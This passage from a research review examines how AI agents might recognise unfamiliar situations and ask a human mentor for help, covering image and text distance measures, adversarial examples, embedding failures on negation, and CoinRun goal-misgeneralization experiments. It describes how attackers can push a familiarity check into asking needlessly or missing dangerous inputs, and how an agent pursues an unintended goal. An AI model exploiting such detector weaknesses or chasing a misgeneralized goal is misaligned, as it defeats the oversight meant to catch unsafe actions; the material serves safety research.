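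Liu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want the input distance to be semantically meaningful, and argue that the two limits usually lead a network to preserve such a distance instead of pixel distance. The upper limit discourages the network from reacting to meaningless changes in pixels, and the lower limit discourages it from ignoring meaningful changes. But their proof for residual blocks takes the input distance as given, so it holds even for a poor one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) writes the limits with separate distances for inputs and features. A designer could therefore insert a better input distance, but if they had one for photographs, they could give it to the agent directly.

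### Adversarial examples and separated classes

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. Many researchers took these altered photographs, called adversarial examples, as evidence that networks aren't smooth.

Part of the effect comes from many small changes adding up. Suppose a network computes its score for "green light" by multiplying each of the 120,000 values in the junction picture by 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker moves every value by one brightness step in the direction that lowers the score. The new picture is only 1.4 from the original in pixel distance, a third of the distance to a real red light, but the score falls by 4.7. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by about 0.014. A network can therefore seem stable when tested with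 random noise and still be easy to fool.

This is evidence against the smoothness of the network, not against local generalization, which concerns the mentor's actions and the real risks. A driver would treat both pictures alike. But an agent that measures distance in the network's features has the same weakness as the network. An attacker can make it ask needlessly by moving a familiar picture away from the stored examples, or keep it from asking when it should by moving a dangerous picture close to them. A tight upper limit in SNGP reduces this sensitivity. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* shows that researchers were still working in late 2025 on protecting DINOv2-based detectors against such attacks.

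There is also evidence for smoothness. In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in several standard image collections. Pictures from different classes differed by much more than the changes attackers usually make. So a classifier for these pictures can be both accurate and smooth, even if ordinary training doesn't find one.

Suppose every "stop" picture is at least a distance s from every "go" picture. An agent can score a new picture by its distance to the nearest known "stop" picture minus its distance to the nearest known "go" picture, and choose "go" if the score is positive. Moving a picture by a distance d changes the score by at most 2d, so the score is smooth. The choice is also right for every picture within s/2 of a known one.

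For the agent, such separation makes L = 1/s large enough for all pairs in the collection, since no loss can exceed 1. But it doesn't show how compact the encoding is. Yang and colleagues measured separation by the largest change in any single pixel value, and by that measure the moved fence and the red light are both at distance 1. Their classes were also kinds of objects, such as cats and trucks. Two pictures of the same street can be much more alike than pictures of a cat and a truck and still require different actions.

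### Rating pictures by their probability

Some detectors use a density model instead of a distance. The model is trained on familiar pictures and assigns a probability density to any new one, so a low value should indicate something unfamiliar. But in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to unfamiliar pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

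A picture can have a high density without being typical. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 values of a small photograph as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly all the pictures it generates lie between 53 and 58 units from the center. The uniform picture at the center has the highest density, but the model practically never generates anything like it, because the region around the center is so small.

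Density also depends on how a quantity is recorded. If a car's speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30 meters per second, every speed in that range has the same density. If the designer records the square of the speed instead, the density at 10 meters per second is three times as high as at 30. An agent that asks for help when the density is low could behave differently after this change, even though it adds no information.

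More accurate models don't solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data centered at 0 and unfamiliar data centered at 2, both normal with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns lower densities to numbers farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left assigns lower densities to numbers farther to the right, and its AUROC is 0.92. The wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar data happens to lie to the right of the familiar data. If the unfamiliar data were centered at −2, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 0.08.

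They found the same conflict in real image features. Detection steadily improved as they made a model of ImageNet features fit the familiar pictures less well. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, also failed badly as a detector when they used its training loss as the score.

Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a learner that trains only on familiar data can approach the performance of the best detector in its class, whatever unfamiliar data it meets later. They proved that it generally can't if familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. In the example with centers at 0 and 2, the best rule flags large numbers, but if the unfamiliar data are centered at −2 instead, the best rule flags small ones. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no learner can find the best rule for both.

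Learning can fail even without overlap, but Fang and colleagues found conditions under which it succeeds. For example, if there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, learning roughly requires that a single detector in the class can be nearly the best on both familiar and unfamiliar data at once. A designer therefore needs an assumption about the unfamiliar data too. Local generalization is one such assumption, because it limits what can go wrong in an unseen state based on that state's distance from a known one.

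### Detectors built on large vision models

Training on very large and varied collections encourages models to keep more information, so their features should collapse less. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six such models of the same architecture without further training. With nearest neighbors, DINOv2 outperformed the others by a large margin. But the paper concludes that these models still can't generalize well across the whole feature space.

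Li, Lu and colleagues tried to measure how much information is missing. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, using examples of both, which a real detector never gets. On a difficult set of objects outside every ImageNet class, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95, even with the largest version of DINOv2. This means that when given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, it rated the unfamiliar one as more familiar at least one time in 20. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear method might separate features that a linear one can't. Existing detectors did considerably worse than this classifier. The error from missing information fell only very slowly as models got larger.

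The older distance formulas remain in use alongside the newer models. Researchers published further variants of the Mahalanobis detector in 2026, including *MahaVar* in May and *MaRS* in June.

### Do these detectors compute a suitable distance?

A key open question for Plaut is whether standard detectors in effect compute similarities in a suitable metric space (one with a consistent notion of distance). If they do, a designer could use an existing detector for the familiarity check without constructing the encoding that the theory assumes. He adds that the question arguably applies to every use of Lipschitz continuity in sequential decision-making.

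Some detectors do compute a distance. Cosine distance isn't one in the strict sense, because the distance between two points can exceed the sum of their distances to a third. For three lists of features at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.5 between neighboring lists but 1.5 between the first and last. However, the square root of twice the cosine distance is the straight-line distance between two lists after each is scaled to length 1. Both measures rank examples in the same order, so the nearest-neighbor detector already fits the theory's formula. The square root of the Mahalanobis score is also a straight-line distance once the features have been rescaled, but it is measured to a class average rather than to an example.

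One popular type of detector uses a classifier's confidence in its own answer rather than distance to the data. Liu and colleagues point out that this confidence depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between classes. A picture can be far from this boundary and equally far from every training example. Li, Lu and colleagues tested detectors of this type with 14 networks. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, the detectors accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

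Whether any of these distances is suitable depends on the mentor. An agent with a mentor needs to know whether the mentor's action in a stored example would be nearly as safe in the new situation. This is different from whether a picture comes from a different distribution, which Li, Lu and their coauthors criticize detectors for failing to determine. If the mentor is a driver who brakes for both cats and dogs, a network that confuses the two does no harm. But when a light turns red on a familiar street, the picture still comes from the familiar distribution, even though driving through is no longer as safe as it was a minute earlier.

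The safety guarantee may not require a true distance. In their regret bound, Plaut and colleagues use distance only to show that a wrong action loses at most Lε when the familiarity check accepts it. Any detector that kept this loss below some small number would work for that part of the proof. They also use distance to limit the number of queries, by showing that the agent eventually runs out of unfamiliar states. A detector with both properties would be enough even if the answer to Plaut's question were no.

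The first property is hard to satisfy. In the earlier run of 10,000 steps, the learner made at most 69 wrong proposals. If all 69 were fatal and the detector wrongly accepted 5 percent of them, it would let three or four through. To reduce the expected number to 0.01, the detector could wrongly accept only about one in 7,000.

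## Choosing a distance for language

An agent that reads instructions has the same problem as one that looks through a camera. Before it acts alone, it has to measure how far the current text is from a text for which the mentor took the proposed action. One added word can reverse the right action, and two requests for the same thing may share almost no words. The state may also be much longer than a single request, because many agents act on a record of messages, documents and results from software tools. A sentence near the beginning of that record can determine what is safe at the end.

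### Counting edits

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The table counts edits in whole words, starting from "delete the backup".

| New text | Word edits | Is deleting the backup still right? |
|---|---|---|
| delete the draft | 1 | No |
| do not delete the backup | 2 | No |
| please erase our spare copy of the files | 7 | Yes |

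A threshold of 7 accepts the paraphrase, but also the negation and the changed target. A threshold below 1 rejects those two, but then the agent recognizes only exact repetitions.

Local generalization holds under this distance, but no more usefully than when the designer simply numbers the states. L is 1, so a copied answer may lose all its value after a single edit. The packing argument doesn't help either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words, nearly all meaningless, and any two are at least one edit apart.

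### Distance between embeddings

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train it to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance. As with image features, a similarity of c means a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2c) between lists scaled to length 1.

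Agent software already measures how similar two texts are, for example to decide whether a stored answer fits a new question. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check from a system in use that is meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. It raises an alarm if the similarity between the two falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that did not, and it raised no alarm for any of them. In one case, the original instruction was to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness, and the rewrite was to administer it, but the similarity was 0.96.

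A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because any threshold that rejected all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning would also have rejected all 15 faithful ones. Similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the rewrites that changed the meaning and from 0.869 to 0.993 for the faithful ones. In straight-line distance, the closest rewrite that changed the meaning was about 0.02 from its original, while the closest faithful one was about 0.12 away. The check did worst when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should". In one of the two sets of texts, every such rewrite was closer to its original than any faithful rewrite was.

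This is partly because of how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it in new words replaces nearly all of them. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal and its original shared 72 percent of their distinct words, compared with 6 percent for a full restatement. It is also partly because of training. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding methods learn what words mean from the words around them, which leaves them insensitive to negation and opposites.

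To separate wording from meaning, Frias also built a set of texts in which each original had two variants with the same meaning and two with the opposite meaning. In each pair, one variant used similar words and the other used very different words. As a related control, *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negations with meaningless edits that change the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words). When reversals and paraphrases overlapped equally with the original, the two strongest encoders told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The encoder from the deployed system did no better than chance on the full set.

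So some embeddings do contain the information, but a fixed threshold doesn't extract it. The best cosine similarity cutoff for pairs with similar wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best cutoff for pairs with very different wording. An agent can count shared words, so Frias tried a rule that uses both cosine similarity and word overlap. Frias fitted the rule on the texts with four variants and tested it on the two sets of rewrites from the first experiment. Its balanced accuracy was 75 percent on one set and 53 percent on the other, which came from a separate writing session. The study had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording in each task, and one person labeled them all, so it is better evidence that these checks can fail than of how often they fail.

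### Negation, roles and quantities

Larger studies show which changes embeddings miss. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) started with about 13,000 pairs of paraphrases. They converted one sentence of each pair into a graph of who does what to whom, made one change to the graph, and turned it back into a sentence. They then checked whether 29 embedding models placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was.

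In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to English sentences, but compared both the original and the altered version with a translation of the original. The second column of figures shows their results averaged across 17 models and sentences in about 200 languages.

| Change | Errors against a paraphrase | Errors against a translation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation ("approve" becomes "not approve") | 29% | 16% |
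| Opposite word ("good" becomes "bad") | 31% | 20% |
| Swapped roles (the tiger bites the snake) | 21% | 21% |
| Broader term ("penguin" becomes "bird") | 9% | 21% |

Negation was among the hardest changes in the first study and the easiest in the second. The two studies used different models and languages, but word overlap probably explains part of the difference. In the first study, the altered sentence shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did. In the second, both candidates were English and the reference usually was not, so neither had much of an advantage. The scores of LaBSE, a model trained to match translations, fit this explanation. Its combined score in the first study was 0.97 when the true paraphrases reused most of the original words, but only 0.54 when they did not. It was also among the best models in the second study.

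Swapped roles matter to an agent because they change what an instruction means. "Send Ana's file to Ben" and "send Ben's file to Ana" contain the same words, but following one of them may disclose a confidential record.

Embeddings also capture numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. The embedding of "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to an answer about a 20 percent stake than to one about a 5 percent stake. Averaged over 13 models, the right answer was closer only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56 percent, and the best result was 74 percent, for numbers such as 0.8.

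This test requires more than a familiarity check, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15. But Frias's test only compared distances, and rewrites that changed a quantity were still usually closer to the original than faithful rewrites were. An agent that has seen a nurse's response to a blood pressure of 120/80 could therefore treat 180/110 as familiar.

### How smooth is the language model itself?

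Most networks that compute embeddings and choose actions are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector and repeatedly updates these vectors through self-attention, which gives each token a weighted average of information from all the others. In the standard version, the weights depend on the exponential of a dot product between two vectors.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large. A simplified example with single numbers instead of vectors shows why:

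1. Take three tokens with values 0, 10 and −10. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0.
2. Raise its value from 0 to 0.1. The weights become proportional to exp(0.01), exp(1) and exp(−1), and the output jumps to about 5.8. It has moved 58 times as far as the input.
3. Replace 10 and −10 with 100 and −100, and raise the first value by only 0.01. The output now moves about 5,750 times as far as the input.

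Larger values make the response steeper without limit, so no single L works for all inputs. If the vectors must stay within a fixed radius, a bound exists. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that L then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so the bound for a million-token record is 100 times looser than for a 100-token prompt. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that standard attention is smooth locally, but that the bound grows with both the length and the magnitude of the input.

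Kim and his coauthors remove the dependence on size by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between two vectors. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) confirms that this version has a bound even for unlimited inputs, and notes that designers could also control smoothness by limiting the region the vectors occupy.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that assuming bounded inputs is no real restriction, since a model can receive only finitely many inputs. This is correct, and any function on a finite set of points has some Lipschitz constant, but that constant may be far too large to be useful. Lipschitz bounds on a network also concern the network's response, whereas local generalization concerns the mentor's actions and their risks. Inserting "not" should change an agent's response greatly, so a network whose response changed little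 with small changes in wording would be dangerous.

None of these bounds predicts how often a current model will choose a different action when a user rewords a request. A designer has to measure this for each model by writing several versions of each request and comparing the actions the model chooses. Even if the action never changes in 300 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent. The test also needs pairs in which a small edit, such as adding "not", should change the action, because otherwise a model that ignored the edit would pass.

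### Familiar compared with what?

In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, past experience is clearly defined as the agent's stored list of states in which it saw the mentor act. A language model first learns from enormous amounts of general text during pretraining. Post-training then adjusts its behavior with a much smaller set of examples, such as demonstrations of helpful answers and refusals.

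Plaut points out that developers typically don't release the pretraining data, and that a situation can be familiar from pretraining but not from post-training. Suppose a company's agent receives a request in Welsh to replace the encryption keys on a server. The pretraining data probably contained plenty of Welsh and many manuals on encryption, so the model can carry out the task. Post-training may have included no such request, and the mentor may never have shown who at this company is allowed to make one. The request would then be near the pretraining data but far from both the post-training data and the mentor's examples. The safety guarantee depends on the distance to the mentor's examples, because local generalization does not cover the actions of strangers on the internet.

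Access to the data would not remove every difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the mixture of pretraining sources is usually opaque and uncontrolled, which makes it hard to state which situations it covers. It adds that a deployed model changes its own future inputs, because users adapt their prompts to its answers and developers train later versions on the results. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue that standard corrections handle changes that are observable in the data but not changes in unobserved variables. For instance, an employee and an intruder can send the same request, and no distance between texts will separate them. Lin and her coauthors instead calculate how badly a model could perform for a given strength of the unobserved variables, but someone still has to judge that strength.

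### What text detectors detect

*AP-OOD* (2026) calls OOD detection for natural language "still underexplored" and explains that methods designed for images don't transfer easily, partly because many need a classifier and because language comes in sequences. The work that exists uses very different definitions of unfamiliar text:

- *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, and then inserts typos. This makes it nearly certain that the model has never seen such inputs. The paper also treats unusual styles and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as OOD.
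- *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) starts from a fixed set of prompts. It counts a reworded template, a longer passage or an additional wrong answer option as OOD.
- *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) uses machine-written text as the reference, so ordinary human writing becomes the unfamiliar kind. The distances between human texts are larger than those between machine-written ones.

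These definitions are reasonable for their purposes, but a mentor's action would rarely depend on spelling, the template or whether a person wrote the text. An agent with such a detector would ask for help with a misspelled routine request and might act alone on a well-written request that meant the opposite.

Harmful prompts are closer to what the agent needs to recognize. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tests the nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis distances, among other methods, on text embeddings. The nearest-neighbor distance had an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.84 on collections of toxic text, while the Mahalanobis distance scored as low as 0.22 in one comparison, much worse than guessing. When the threshold was set to misclassify only 5 percent of either the harmful or the harmless prompts, these methods typically misclassified more than 80 percent of the other group. An agent with such a detector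 would either ask almost all the time or miss most of the prompts it should ask about. It would also need to ask about some requests that aren't toxic, such as "Delete the backup."

### Long histories as states

Suppose an agent manages a company's servers. Early in its record, the owner permits it to delete old backups. Forty messages later, the owner writes, "On second thought, leave the backups alone." After 200 messages the disk is full, and the agent's learner proposes deleting a backup. The mentor approved this action in a very similar record that lacked the owner's retraction. The state includes the whole record, so a suitable distance has to put the two records far apart because of that one sentence.

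If the agent embeds each message separately and averages the results, that sentence has little effect on the average. Suppose the sentence moves its message's embedding by 0.28, as far as the reversed drug instruction moved. Over 200 messages, the average moves by 0.28/200, or 0.0014. If the other 199 messages each differ from their counterparts by a distance of 1 in unrelated directions, they move the average by about 0.07, which is 50 times as much. The average also ignores order. A record in which the owner withdraws permission and then restores it can have the same average as one with those two messages reversed. The distance between the two records is then zero, as with the coffee robot's vase, so no threshold can separate them.

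Embedding a longer text as a whole can take order into account, but it may lose the important sentence. In the study by Michail and colleagues, models' accuracy fell by about 16 percent on average between single sentences and paragraphs, although only one sentence differed in each case. This suggests that surrounding text makes a decisive sentence harder to detect, though a paragraph is far shorter than the record of an agent that has worked for days, and none of the changes was a withdrawn permission.

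A long record is also close to its own earlier versions. If an agent has a 50,000-word record and a tool returns 20 more words, the new state is only 20 word edits from the previous one, while records from other tasks may be tens of thousands of edits away. The nearest example is then usually the mentor's last answer in the same task. Suppose the mentor had just approved a command, and the 20 new words show that it would run on the live database. The distance check would still accept the old approval, even though the agent now has a reason to ask again.

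The agent can avoid the averaging by comparing records message by message, as some image detectors compare patches. It could require every message to have a close match in some record where the mentor approved the deletion. But a message withdrawing permission could still find a match, because one of those records might contain a withdrawal that applied to a different folder or that the owner later reversed. The agent therefore has to match the permission, what it applies to and its current status together.

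A designer could make this easier by storing permissions separately from the conversation. Each entry would name an action, an object, the person who gave permission and whether it is still in force. The familiarity check could then require an exact match on these entries and use a looser distance for the rest. This replaces one unreliable comparison with a short list of facts that people can inspect. However, the system still has to turn an instruction like "leave the backups alone" into a change in the list. If a language model does that and misses one withdrawal in 1,000, the agent will act on the withdrawn permission and the check won't flag the situation as unfamiliar.

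### The case for and against similarity

Plaut's defense of the similarity assumption rests on the designer's freedom to choose the encoding. The best evidence for this view comes from tests of what embeddings contain. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to a concept moved an image-and-text model's text embedding by 31 percent of its length. The direction was fairly consistent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts. The paper concludes that the model encodes negation but similarity scores do not reflect it. This is a milder problem than feature collapse, because a better distance could give more weight to the direction of negation.

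Models also generalize considerably across wording. The best model in the translation study chose the original over an altered version about 90 percent of the time for sentences in some 200 languages, which would be impossible if its embeddings reflected only shared words. But this test measures only which of two candidates is closer. A familiarity threshold also requires a given distance to mean about the same risk everywhere, and Michail and his coauthors say that their measure doesn't assess this.

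A suitable encoding always exists, so the case against similarity depends on whether anyone can compute it before knowing the mentor's answer. Frias's failed repairs are the most direct evidence on this question. One was the rule based on word overlap. Another replaced the distance with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and its AUROC fell from 0.83 on one set of texts to 0.53 on the set from the separate writing session. Retraining encoders on examples of negation, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* proposes, may work better, but a designer would have to test the retrained encoders on other people's writing and on changes other than negation.

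The remaining error rate is also high compared with what a safety guarantee allows. At equal word overlap, the best encoder in Frias's study placed a reversal closer to the original than it placed a paraphrase in about one comparison in ten. In the earlier run of 10,000 steps with 69 potentially fatal proposals, the guarantee allowed the familiarity check to wrongly accept only about one in 7,000.

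## Testing whether the agent's signal tracks unfamiliarity

A detector that does well on collections of pictures or texts may still fail to make an agent ask for help in time. A designer has to test this by putting the agent in a changed environment and recording when it asks and how well it performs. Researchers have done this mostly in video games, where an agent can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone.

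### The test procedure

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used a procedure that works for any help signal in the form of a number:

1. Train the agent in one environment, and find a mentor who does well in a changed version of it.
2. Record the signal at every step in the original environment, and use percentiles of these values as thresholds.
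3. Run the agent in the changed environment with each threshold. Whenever the signal crosses the threshold, the mentor chooses the action.
4. Plot the average return (the total reward per episode) against how often the agent asked.
5. Plot the same for an agent that asks at random.

Help from a good mentor usually raises the return no matter when it comes, so a return that rises with more help says little about the signal unless it is compared with help given at random. Suppose the agent collects 10 points in 80 percent of episodes and nothing in the rest, averaging 8, while the mentor always collects 10. If the mentor takes over a random 30 percent of episodes, the average return is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6. The signal is informative only if the agent averages more than 8.6 when it uses the signal to request the same amount of help. With a perfect signal, the agent would ask for help in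 exactly the 20 percent of episodes where it would otherwise fail, and the average return would be 10.

If the mentor takes over for the rest of the episode when the agent asks for help, the designer should count the share of episodes in which the agent asks. If the mentor returns control after each action, the share of steps better measures the mentor's work. Curves in these two units are not comparable, because an agent that asks once in every 100-step episode asks in all episodes but on only 1 percent of steps.

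### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end, and Plaut reports that the trained agent collects it about 95 percent of the time. When the coin can be anywhere, the agent often runs past it to the right-hand wall, still dodging enemies. Langosco, Koch and colleagues introduced this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They use "goal misgeneralization" to mean that an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

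They found that the failure became rarer as they randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find them anywhere in the level. A designer who knows that the coin's position matters can therefore fix the problem in training, and help signals are meant for changes that nobody thought to include there.

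Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on levels with moved coins and used it as the mentor. They tested each signal on 1,000 levels. Five signals came from the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions: the highest probability, the probability of the action it chose, the raw scores (logits) behind each of these, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability.

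All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. These signals also seem to have hardly responded to the change. By definition, a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask on 20 percent of steps in the training levels. In the changed levels it still asked on very nearly 20 percent, although a signal that responded to moved coins should have made it ask more often.

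Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that fits a small sphere around the features of familiar observations and scores a new one by its distance from the center. It did better than the action signals when it used the agent's internal features, but barely better when it used the raw picture, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

Trinh and colleagues also tried an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what it saw. It clearly beat all five action signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD. They suspect that it did well because it asked throughout the level, so the mentor could guide it before it missed the coin.

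Plaut summarizes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the mentor keeps control until the level ends, and "random" means a single coin toss at the start of the level. The step-by-step coin toss is a separate method called Heuristic.

| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a request | The mentor chooses one action | The mentor finishes the level |
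| Random comparison | Coin toss at every step | One coin toss per level |
| Coin toss at every step | Beat the action signals | One of the two best methods |
| Highest action probability | Worse than the random comparison | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | About equal to the random comparison | No better than the random comparison |
| Ensemble of networks | Not tested | No better than the random comparison |

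The step-by-step toss uses no information about the state, but it makes a request more likely the longer a level lasts. Suppose the agent either finds the coin within 50 steps or stays at the wall until time runs out after 500. If it asks with probability 0.002 per step, it asks in 9.5 percent of the levels it could solve alone and 63 percent of those it could not. If it can solve 80 percent of levels alone and the mentor never fails, it asks in about 20 percent of levels and collects the coin in 93 percent. With one toss per level and the same number of requests, it would collect the coin in only 84 percent.

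Plaut gives the same explanation: an agent that has worked on a level for a long time without solving it should probably ask. He points out that this works only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun, and suggests a version in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. If the wall killed the agent after 50 steps in the example, failed levels would be as short as successful ones, and the advantage over one toss per level would disappear.

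The highest action probability may also have done better in the follow-up because the wall is harmless. An agent that asks for help only at the wall has already missed the coin, but a mentor who keeps control can turn back for it.

### High return without recognition

Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies directly on the changed levels to see how much room for improvement remained. A real designer usually could not do this. One policy received the raw picture, and the other received only the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor alone.

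| What the help policy saw | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

When the policy saw the raw picture, it asked for help because of the coin. When it saw only the agent's features, it asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, and let the mentor find the best landing. That policy earned a high return without recognizing what had changed. A designer therefore needs to measure how often the agent asks with and without the unfamiliar feature, in addition to the return curve.

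Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all, because training never rewarded the agent for distinguishing it from the end of the level. This is feature collapse, as with the coffee robot and the vase. The evidence is indirect, since the agent's behavior may not depend on everything its features represent. Training a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from the agent's features would be a more direct test.

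### Choosing one threshold in advance

A curve shows how well the signal works at every threshold, but the designer has to choose one for the deployed agent before it meets unfamiliar states. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) simulates the change in environment with two substitute agents. The trained agent takes the place of the mentor, and a weaker agent, trained on only a few tasks, takes the place of the agent that needs help. The designer then picks the threshold that works best for this pair in the original environment. To make the second agent suitably weak, the designer must know roughly how badly the real agent will do after the change.

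Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. They subtracted a penalty for each step under the mentor's control and combined the results for several penalty sizes into one score. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Signals based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. The games included CoinRun, but its levels changed in difficulty, not in the position of the coin.

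Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions improved results only slightly in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. Help policies trained in the test environment did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the simplicity of existing methods, most of which compare a single number with a threshold. But the trained policies had also practiced on the test tasks with the mentor, so some or all of the gap may come from that practice rather than from a richer policy.

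### Token probabilities

The probability a language model assigns to its own answer is a signal that doesn't require a measure of distance. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this signal on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The published study covers 15 models and five sets of questions.

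Such probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the answers given a 90 percent probability are right. An agent with calibrated probabilities could limit its error rate to 1 percent by answering only when its probability of being right is above 99 percent. Earlier work had found that models are well calibrated before developers tune them for chat. The chat models in this study were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated.

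An overconfident model's confidence scores can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, a threshold between the two separates them perfectly. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for five of the 14 chat models in the 2024 version.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC for predicting correctness |
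|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

More accurate models generally had more informative probabilities (correlation 0.83), although Mixtral was an exception. Plaut infers that chat tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so applying the trend to current models is an extrapolation.

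The researchers also let the models abstain, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. Twenty labeled questions were enough to choose a threshold that substantially improved the scores. Choosing a threshold requires much more data when errors are irreparable, because the penalty is much larger. With a penalty of c points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 67 percent for a penalty of 2 but 99.9 percent for a penalty of 999. Confirming 99.9 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 answers above the threshold without an error.

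Plaut acknowledges that multiple-choice questions don't reflect how people now use language models, often for tasks with many steps. Low confidence also differs from unfamiliarity in language models, as it does in image classifiers.

### Prompted quitting

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks with many steps. Without a mentor to ask, the agent could either continue or quit. Plaut reports that they gave 12 language models the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a test of agents that use software tools. Another language model then rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

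Adding a sentence that told the agent it could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. More detailed instructions required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. These instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety on average, though some lost more helpfulness than the open models did.

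The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the agents did not quit indiscriminately, if the model that rated them was reliable. But the experiment doesn't show that quitting caused the improvement, because the detailed prompt also includes an instruction to act carefully. Plaut and his coauthors plan to add a prompt that emphasizes safety without mentioning quitting. It would also be useful to compare the agents with one that quits at random equally often. The results come from a single benchmark, and each prompt gives one point instead of a curve. We can't tell from an average gain of 0.40 how often the agents still did something irreparable.

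### What an imperfect detector does to the guarantee

The theorem for an agent with a mentor assumes exact distances, and Plaut leaves noisy detection to future work. But the regret bound of Plaut and colleagues allows a rough calculation. With exact distances, the bound is LεR, where R is an upper bound on the expected number of wrong proposals.

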